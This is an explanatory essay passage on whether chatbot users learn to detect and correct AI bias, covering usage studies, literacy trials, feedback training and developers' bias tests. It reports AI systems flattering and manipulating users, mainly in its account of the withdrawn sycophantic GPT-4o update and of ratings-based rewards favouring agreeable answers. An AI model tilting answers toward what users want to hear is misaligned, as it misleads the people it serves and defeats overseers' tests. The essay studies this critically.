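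Experienced users also more often refined a piece of work over several exchanges and less often handed over a whole task with one instruction. With each additional year since signing up, the schooling needed to understand their prompts rose by almost a year.

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the report's lead authors, said that the analysis "shows you can develop skills" for getting more out of language models. The report itself is more cautious and offers learning by doing as one of three possible explanations. Another is that people who signed up early may have been more technical to begin with. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and raising money for a startup, while those with the newest users included writing haikus and choosing food for a party. The third is that people who got poor results may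 have stopped using Claude and so be missing from the data.

People leaving could produce the whole gap. Suppose that half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the rest in 60%, so that the average is 70%. Six months later, 70% of the more successful users are still there but only 30% of the less successful ones. If nobody has learned anything and everyone who stayed uses Claude equally often, the average success rate is now

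0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%.

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's controls would not remove such an effect because they account for the tasks people do, not for their ability. To distinguish learning from the effect of users leaving, researchers would need to follow the same users from their first week.

The success rate is a poor guide to bias because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. If a manager asks for a shortlist of five applicants and gets a sensible-looking one, the conversation is successful even if the list favors men. Like the manager, Claude may not notice the bias, since GPT-4 mostly failed to detect bias in its own answers when Bai and her colleagues asked it to check them. Flattery could even raise the success rate, because someone who is told her business plan is excellent is likely to leave satisfied.

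### How often users question an answer

A month earlier, Anthropic (2026) had published its AI Fluency Index, which comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic used Claude to check 9,830 conversations from a week in January, all with several exchanges, for 11 useful behaviors by users. The table shows six of these behaviors, with separate figures for the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced a finished item, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

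| What the user did | All conversations | With a finished item | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Gave examples of a good result | 41.1% | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specified the format | 30.0% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Spotted missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

In about five out of six conversations, users never questioned Claude's reasoning, and in more than nine out of ten they did not visibly check a fact. When Claude produced a finished item, people gave it more direction but checked its work less. The rate of spotting missing context was 5.2 percentage points lower, questioning the reasoning 3.1 points lower, and checking facts 3.7 points lower, which means people checked facts about 40% less often.

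There may be good reasons for this. People can test an app by running it, and a party invitation doesn't need fact-checking. But a polished document may also just look finished, and many outputs in which bias does harm, such as job advertisements and reference letters, are polished.

Users who refined their work over several exchanges questioned the AI's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for those who did not. They also spotted missing context four times as often. Experienced users refine more, so these differences could support the claim that users adapt, but they could also reflect the length of the conversations. A user can only question an answer by writing another message, and a longer conversation gives her more chances to do so. If she has a 1.6% chance of questioning the reasoning each time she replies, she will do so at least once in about 3% of conversations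 with two replies and about 18% of those with twelve. If the refined conversations were that much longer, their length alone would explain the gap in how often users questioned the reasoning.

Anthropic points out that the data are correlational, so one behavior may not cause another. People with demanding tasks may both refine more and question more. In that case, telling everyone to keep the conversation going would not make them more critical, and it could make the chatbot more sycophantic.

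The figures probably understate how much people check, because Claude saw only what they typed. Anthropic interviewed 129 participants in its Claude Academy about how they check Claude's work, and they most often described comparing it with something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test, a colleague or another AI. These participants are presumably more careful than most people, yet the main obstacle they reported was a lack of expertise in the subject, not a lack of time. Lack of expertise is a bigger problem for bias than for factual errors, because someone new to a subject may not know what an answer has left out.

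Habits that people learn in conversation may also matter less as chatbots do more of the work alone. A later report by Anthropic (2026), from June, compared ordinary chats with Claude Code, a tool that can carry out long tasks by itself. The typical chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single prompt. The requests were similar, so the difference came mostly from how people used the tool. Someone who gives one instruction and gets a finished article has no draft to question along the way, although she can still read the result critically.

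### Lessons in prompting

*Prompt Coach* (2026) tested developers' prompts for coding tasks before and after they used an automated tutor. Before the lessons, the correlation between their years of programming experience and the quality of their prompts was 0.11, so experience accounted for only about 1% of the variation. The developers scored about 80 for clarity but only 51 for stating constraints. An instruction to ignore an applicant's name is also a constraint, so correcting for bias through prompts relies on something that even these developers, who give computers exact instructions for a living, did badly.

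The prompts got better after the tutoring, and every participant agreed that the tutor had helped. But the prompt scores came from a language model with the same setup as the tutor's evaluator, so participants may have learned partly how to score well on that evaluator.

*Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) found that training improved both people's prompts and the conversations that followed. The training accounted for roughly 8% to 9% of the variation in each measure (eta squared of 0.083 and 0.090). Which of three guidelines people learned made no detectable difference. Because the experiment compared the same people before and after training, some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

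*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) followed students in an introductory programming course for six weeks after a brief lesson on prompting a chatbot to help them learn rather than do the work for them. The students reported that they kept using the technique, and some reported applying it to other subjects. One gave the chatbot old mathematics exams and asked for a similar mock exam that it could mark. Students also became more confident in their prompting, and those who gained more confidence had generally gained more skill. Final exam results did not differ between students who received different versions of the lesson.

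These lessons taught people to get more useful answers, and there is little reason to doubt that people can learn this. A student who asks for a mock exam and gets a page of solutions sees the problem immediately and can reword her request. If the mock exam used only men's names for the engineers, she would have no such obvious sign of a problem.

### Lessons about how AI fails

AI literacy lessons try to improve judgement directly, by explaining how models work and where they go wrong. The results depend a good deal on the lesson. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short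 general introduction. All the students then did eight mathematics puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong in half of the cases, and the students decided whether to accept it.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce in such a small group. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% for the others, and this difference was statistically significant. Overall, they judged about 4.6 out of eight answers correctly, while the others judged about 5.0 correctly.

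We can calculate d′, the measure of skill from the photograph experiments, from the shares of correct and wrong answers that each group accepted. It was 0.37 for students who read the longer text and 0.73 for those who did not. This difference could be due to chance. The text made students more suspicious, but there is no sign that it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment also penalized suspicion unusually heavily, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the choices if a student rejected it. A student who rejected a correct answer could no longer choose it, whereas outside the experiment she could have worked through the puzzle and ended up agreeing with ChatGPT.

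Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments that had better results but used simulated AI systems instead of ChatGPT. Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. This told people when to be careful, which is more useful than a general reason for doubt. By contrast, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau simply urged people to be sceptical of an AI whose advice was getting worse, which tended to harm performance, according to the German research centre TRR 318.

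A longer lesson that included practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school with pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

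Two days later, they and pupils who had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this. Pupils who had taken the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. After accepting one, the workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better.

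This is the best evidence here that a short lesson can improve both directing and judging. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The final comparison was between 76 workshop pupils and 40 others. The faults were also relatively easy to find, because pupils had the full problem on paper and could see that an answer did not deal with it. Clerc and colleagues say the workshop did not cover recognising sycophancy or checking facts against outside sources.

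Self-reported AI skills are a weak substitute for tests like these. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about how they monitor their own thinking did not reliably predict what they did with the chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 141 people who took it rated their AI literacy nearly 0.6 standard deviations higher than the 133 people in the control group did, but trust in AI fell in both groups. The control group's materials also discussed the limitations of AI, which may have been enough to lower trust without the role-playing.

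Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, similarly complain that the evidence that courses for teachers work comes mostly from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which show little about what teachers do afterwards. They instead trained 87 university educators, had them build chatbots and analysed more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. The educators' tests did not match how other people later used the chatbots. A developer or teacher who tries a few polite questions may never see the biased answer that a student gets.

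Knowing more about AI can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people using ChatGPT generally overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy did so most. Ofcom found similar overconfidence in people's ability to recognise advertising.

### Lateral reading

Lateral reading, or leaving a source to see what others say about it, was taught well before ChatGPT, so there is better evidence about teaching it. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes earlier Stanford research, which found that professional fact-checkers read this way, while historians and university students did not and were much more easily fooled by dubious sites.

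The technique goes against what many people learned at school, which was to read a page closely for signs of quality. The *Online Supplemental Materials for Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* include a lesson with two examples. Looking up the Against Malaria Foundation shows that it is a respected charity that independent evaluators rate highly, though its website's ".com" address, plain design and prominent requests for money might put a student off. In the other example, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers cites a specific fact in a post and links to an article, but a quick search shows that he sells dietary supplements and that American regulators have warned him about illegal medical claims. The lesson therefore teaches students when to trust a source as well as when to doubt one, which the text about ChatGPT failed to do.

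In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested six such lessons, each just under an hour long, in the high schools of an urban district in the American Midwest. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more than 228 students in ordinary government classes. Andrews reports that the taught students' scores doubled, but only to half of the possible points. That is a large gain for six lessons, but the students would still misjudge many sites.

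Andrews calls the study a randomised experiment, but Wineburg and colleagues describe a "matched/control design". If they matched classes instead of assigning them at random, the groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. The students took the final test at the end of the same semester, so the study can't show how long the skill lasted.

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) found similar benefits among American college students. The 136 who had lessons were more likely than the 94 who did not to read laterally and to judge the material correctly. Students who attempted more of the online assignments tended to improve more, perhaps because the practice helped or because keener students both attempted more and learned more. In other studies, lessons in judging sources usually help too, but the size of the benefit varies widely.

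Unlike most of the lessons about AI, the Stanford test dealt with slanted sources. It asked students about an article by eBay's chief executive on how technology helps small businesses, and about a climate change website funded by fossil fuel companies. Such pages can mislead without saying anything false. A student only needs to find out who is behind the page and what they stand to gain.

Applying this to a chatbot is harder. A user can look up the sources an answer cites, which would expose many of the partisan "pink slime" sites that chatbots cited in the NewsGuard test. But knowing which company made the chatbot tells her little about the slant of any one answer, as Grok shows, and if the answer cites no sources, she has nobody to look up. She could search for the subject elsewhere in her own words, since copying the answer's wording can lead her to sources that share its slant. The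 trials by Wineburg and Brodsky predate ChatGPT and tested none of this.

### A button for checking

Developers can make checking easier instead of teaching people to check. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Some people got the answer in a chatty, personal style and others in a more impersonal one.

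People found the false advice more credible when the assistant was chatty. Liao and Sundar trace this to a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot read emotions. The rule makes people wary of a machine's advice, but a conversational style keeps them from thinking of it. People may therefore start with some useful scepticism and lose it because of the product's conversational style.

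The experiment also varied how participants could check answers. One group had no way to check, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, nearly half of those given the choice used the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. General warnings have also had weak or inconsistent effects in other experiments.

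"Nearly half" probably describes about 120 people, if the four groups were of similar size. The share is likely to be higher than in everyday use, because participants knew they were testing a new product, had only one answer to deal with and had the button in front of them. In the AI Fluency Index, users visibly checked facts in fewer than one conversation in ten. People who click by choice may also be more suspicious to begin with, which would explain some of their lower trust, but this objection does not apply to people who were required to click.

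People in the health experiment didn't have to write a good prompt or know anything about AI to benefit from the button. A button like this can catch a false claim about ginger and chemotherapy, but not a one-sided summary in which every sentence is true. Catching slant would take a different button, perhaps one that shows the strongest opposing case, like the "Search Broadly" button that most people in Leung and Urminsky's survey said they would like.

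### Directing compared with judging

| Kind of learning or help | Directing the tool | Judging the output |
|---|---|---|
| Six months or more with Claude | More refining and slightly more success | Not measured |
| Prompting lessons | Better prompts | Not measured |
| Short text about ChatGPT | Not measured | More suspicion, no clear gain in skill |
| Two-hour workshop | Fewer bad prompts accepted, more follow-up questions | Better at recognising inadequate answers |
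| Lateral reading lessons | Not measured | Better at recognising dubious websites |
| Verification button | Not measured | Less belief in false advice among those who clicked |

Practice and prompting lessons have mostly made people better at directing chatbots, though this may be because researchers have focused on that skill. Gains in judging the answers came from structured lessons or from a change to the product. Similarly, search engine users learned to find things far better than they learned to recognise paid results.

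The distinction matters for how much bias users could remove. In the earlier invented example, prompting reduced the average bias by 10%. If users got better at directing the chatbot, so that everyone who noticed the bias knew a correcting prompt instead of only half of them, the reduction would double to 20%. A lesson that raised the share of users who notice the bias from 40% to 80%, with nothing else changed, would have the same effect. The Stanford lessons achieved a doubling with dubious websites, but that took six lessons with trained teachers, and lessons about chatbots would have to work on single answers that look reasonable.

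None of these trials tested whether people got better at recognising demographic or political bias in a chatbot's answers. The closest thing to a lesson in recognising such bias is the implicit association test in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Taking the test did not significantly change how far people followed a biased AI.

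## Whether AI systems learn from their users

The last step of the adaptation claim is that users' corrections reach the developers and improve the model. A user's better prompt helps other people only if the developer collects data from the conversation and trains on it in the right way.

### What search engines learned from clicks

Search companies faced this problem first. They can pay experts to judge which results are good, or they can count clicks, which cost them almost nothing. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, explain why raw counts mislead and how to correct them. In their simplest model, people click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, so

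chance of a click = chance that people look at the result × chance that it is relevant.

Suppose that 90% of searchers look at the first result, which is relevant to 30% of them. It gets 27 clicks per 100 searches. Only 20% look at the fifth result, which is relevant to 60% of them, and it gets 12. If the two pages had started in each other's places, the better one would have got 54 clicks and the worse one 6. An engine that ranked pages by raw clicks would therefore keep these two pages in whichever order they started.

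An engine can correct for this by dividing each click count by the chance that people saw the result. This gives 27 / 0.9 = 30 for the first page and 12 / 0.2 = 60 for the fifth, which are the correct relevance figures. The engine can estimate these chances by moving lower results to the top at random in a small number of searches and measuring how many more clicks they get there. Joachims and colleagues found that their method substantially improved the results of a working search engine. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) reports that on eBay's data, two ranking models with such a correction did better than one without it.

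The correction depends on accurate estimates of how many searchers looked at each result. If 40% of searchers had looked at the fifth result, its 12 clicks would mean a relevance of 30%, no higher than the first result's. The correction also can't help a page that nobody sees, because that page gets no clicks.

A more serious limit for the adaptation claim is that the method removes only the distortion caused by page layout. If searchers prefer articles that agree with them, the corrected counts measure that preference more accurately. Search engines did learn from their users, but they mainly learned what people wanted to click on, and engineers had to correct the users' data before it was much use even for that.

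### Corrections that stay with one user

A chatbot can save a user's instructions, or details about her, in its memory and use them in later conversations, but this does not change the model for anyone else. Changing it for other users requires feedback training, in which the developer trains the model on users' ratings, choices or conversations.

Memory could in principle make a chatbot fairer to its user, but it can also give the chatbot information about what she would like to hear. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton experiment with 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before the American midterm elections. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point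 scale from −3 (most favorable to the Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to the Republicans). The researchers did not tell the models which answers had used memory.

With memory on, the answers moved very slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or around a tenth of a point. Some answers changed much more. One Democrat in Michigan asked whom to vote for if they cared most about protecting democracy. The answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers about voting made such a recommendation, both with memory on.

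Memory can also bring an answer closer to neutral. A Republican in Ohio got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. But with memory, a Democrat asking the same question might have got an even more slanted answer. The results are preliminary, and these two examples probably exaggerate the usual effect because the researchers selected them. On average, though, ChatGPT had adapted to its users' politics without becoming more neutral.

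### How ratings become a reward

Feedback training usually uses a reward, which is a score for each answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, scores the answers it writes, and changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores depend on several criteria, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

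A standard way to turn people's preferences into scores is to show them two answers, A and B, and record the share *p* who prefer A. The scores then have to satisfy

score of A − score of B = ln[p / (1 − p)].

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The difference is the same whether they prefer A because it is more accurate or because it flatters them.

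Training can make a model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of people prefer. In a common version of the method, a setting called β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.41/β). A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would give A 60% of the time with β at 1, but about 98% of the time with β at 0.1. At the lower setting, the people who preferred B would hardly ever see it. Glickman and Sharot's image-recognition program exaggerated a small human bias in a similar way.

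This process can cancel out political slant while encouraging sycophancy. If half the raters prefer answers that lean left and half prefer answers that lean right, p is 50% and the difference in scores is ln(1) = 0. But people on both sides like answers that agree with them, so their ratings all push towards sycophancy. A politically balanced group of raters could therefore produce a model that has no slant on average but still tilts each answer towards the views of the person asking. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges that people tend to prefer responses that match their politics.

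Better prompting does not solve this. If a user asks for the strongest case on each side and gives the resulting answer a thumbs-up, training on that rating makes a balanced answer more likely when someone asks for one. It may do little for someone who asks only why rent control is a good idea. The effect might carry over to some extent, and a developer could also look for conversations in which users asked for a fairer version and treat the first answer as a failure. But users who miss the bias won't ask for a fairer version, and they may well give the biased answer a thumbs-up.

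### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of ratings making a chatbot worse is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company released it over two days, starting on Thursday the 24th. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

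The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in what users like. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than an honest one, while users' ratings score it 0.41 higher. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have the remaining weight, the flattering answer's advantage is

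0.41 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w.

Training discourages flattery when the main signal has a weight of 0.6 (the result is −0.14) but encourages it when the weight is 0.4 (the result is +0.05).

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

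The case gives the adaptation claim some support, since many users complained publicly and OpenAI acted within days. But users had also approved of the model in the trial. Perhaps people enjoy one flattering answer and object only after they see a dozen, or after other people's screenshots make the pattern obvious. The change was also sudden enough for users to compare the new ChatGPT with the one from the week before, which they could not have done if sycophancy had increased slowly over a year. OpenAI has not separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of its other changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

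OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block the release of a model that behaved badly, even if users liked it in a trial. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change may help with advice that turns out badly, but users can stay satisfied for years if they never find out that an answer was slanted.

Some of the preferences used in training come from paid workers rather than ordinary users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that such workers help improve the company's models by choosing between answers. It lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The list does not mention customers' chats, though the private datasets could include some. To the extent that a company relies on paid workers,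 its customers can get better at spotting bias without the model learning from them.

### Developers' own tests

Developers can also look for bias themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults:

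- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier ones. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and those with liberal wording produced the most.

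OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is so low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations on the Claude app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, OpenAI's figure would mean that fewer than about one in 575 political responses showed signs of bias, which is still very few.

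A Forum AI study in May 2026 reached a very different result, finding that four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the 90% figure includes factual errors, which appeared in nearly 36% of the election answers, and OpenAI's test did not cover web search. But they show how much the result depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Edwards objects that OpenAI's five faults measure whether ChatGPT acts like an opinionated person rather than whether its information is accurate.

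A month later, Anthropic published its test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as asking for an essay in favor of each party's health policy. A Claude model then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Anthropic calls this property even-handedness, and the table shows the scores for it.

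| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
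| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, no system prompt | 94.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it has since updated the test. The April figures come from a later Anthropic post, and the October figure comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This automated news site could not find out how many pairs the 99% was based on, so it ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the models. A judge from another company found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. That is reassuring, but even 36 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 92%.

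Claude may be biased when it judges models from its own company, so Anthropic compared its judgements with GPT-5's. The two models agreed on 92% of the answers they both judged, while human raters in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt had asked.

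According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor because it gave more equal treatment to requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user. It also refused 2.1% of political prompts, down from 5.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also reports slightly more even-handed answers than Opus 5 gave. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers back to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

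Anthropic achieves even-handedness partly through the system prompt and partly through training that rewards answers for matching traits the company has written down. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could tell whether the model is liberal or conservative. The standard therefore comes from the developer rather than from users' ratings. Users may have influenced it by complaining, and governments may have influenced it too. Edwards points out that a few months before OpenAI published its test, the Trump administration had barred "woke" AI from federal contracts.

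### What the tests can miss

A completely sycophantic chatbot could get a perfect score for even-handedness, because it would argue equally well for whichever side was asking. Anthropic therefore also measures the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share in November 2025, at 46%. Not every answer should include opposing views, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want them. OpenAI's test addresses sycophancy more directly by penalising answers that amplify the user's slant.

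A model may also have learned not to show a preference it still has. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

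Few people ask such questions. Anthropic found requests for voting advice in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. In the Princeton experiment, ChatGPT almost never named a candidate. Some of the difference between the two models may also come from their search results. Grok's included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. Even so, Convovo's result suggests that a model can give balanced answers to ordinary questions and still lean heavily to one side when it has to choose.

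Larger tests with ordinary tasks are more encouraging. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, that six models wrote on 107 issues before the Swedish election. The models did not favor any one party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which differed clearly on migration, crime and gender. One of the researchers linked this to Elon Musk's stated wishes for the model. A developer's own tests will not correct a lean that the developer wants.

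Tests of demographic bias have a similar weakness. The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a standard test in which the model must answer which of two book club organisers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. When the text didn't contain the answer, the model always answered that it was impossible to tell. But GPT-4 had already done almost as well in experiments by Bai and her colleagues, and it still gave stereotyped answers in other tasks.

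Users could contribute to better tests. Andrew Hall, who helped run the survey of perceived slant described earlier, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure how users perceive their models and adjust them. This kind of survey could work better than thumbs-up ratings because the company would ask people directly about slant and could choose a politically balanced group. It would catch only the slant that readers can see, however.

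### From models to people and back to models

Users could make AI systems worse over time if they take on a model's bias and later models learn from them. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that this is happening. They say that biased outputs shape people's decisions, those decisions lead to biased outcomes, and the outcomes enter the text and ratings that train the next model, making each generation of models more biased than the last.

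The first link has good evidence, at least within a single session. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite the hiring experiment by Wilson and others, and the experiments on invented diseases and sad faces also support the link. The paper gives no evidence that biased decisions return to training data. The GPT-4o case shows that users' ratings can affect a model, but it does not show a bias passing from a model to its users and back, because people liked flattery long before chatbots existed.

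The paper also cites several studies in which newer models were more biased than older ones. We would expect this trend if the loop were operating, but other causes could also produce it, and it does not always hold. In the comparison of 14 models that screened job applications, the racial gap in OpenAI's models had disappeared by 2026.

How much the loop matters depends on three quantities. Let a be the factor by which a model exaggerates the bias in its training data, t the share of the model's bias that its users take on, and s the share of the next model's training data that those users produce. If these stay the same from one generation to the next and people's original bias does not change, the model's bias eventually settles at

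1 / (1 − a × t × s)

times its original level. If a × t × s is 1 or more, the bias keeps growing until something else stops it.

Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces gives rough values for the first two. The people whose answers trained the program were biased towards "sad" by 3 percentage points and the program by 15, so a was about 5. New participants shifted by 11.5 points, or 77% of the program's bias. With these values, if users of the old model produced 1% of the new model's training data, the bias would grow by 4%. If they produced 10%, it would grow by 62%, and above about 26% it would grow without limit. If users adopted only a fifth of the bias, as in the longer experiment with moving dots, and produced 10% of the data, the bias would grow by 11%.

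These values may not carry over directly to chatbots, because they come from simple tasks and a small program trained on inconsistent answers. Developers also filter their data and train against biases they know about, which would lower a. But the calculation shows that the argument depends heavily on s, which the paper does not estimate.

A model's bias can also reach later models without passing through people, since Anthropic trains its models partly on text that other models have generated. Developers can check this text for bias before using it, but users have no say in it. Some biases may not come from human data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a study in which models favored text written by other models, and another in which models developed biases towards invented social groups, even though the groups were equally good at the task. Such biases could arise even if users never took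 on any bias from AI.

The paper calls for a public register of models' biases. It also calls on developers to disclose their data sources and give researchers access to older models and to versions from different stages of training. With that access, researchers could begin to measure how much of a new model's training data comes from people who had used an earlier one. The paper discloses that one of its authors, Steven Lehr, owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from AI.
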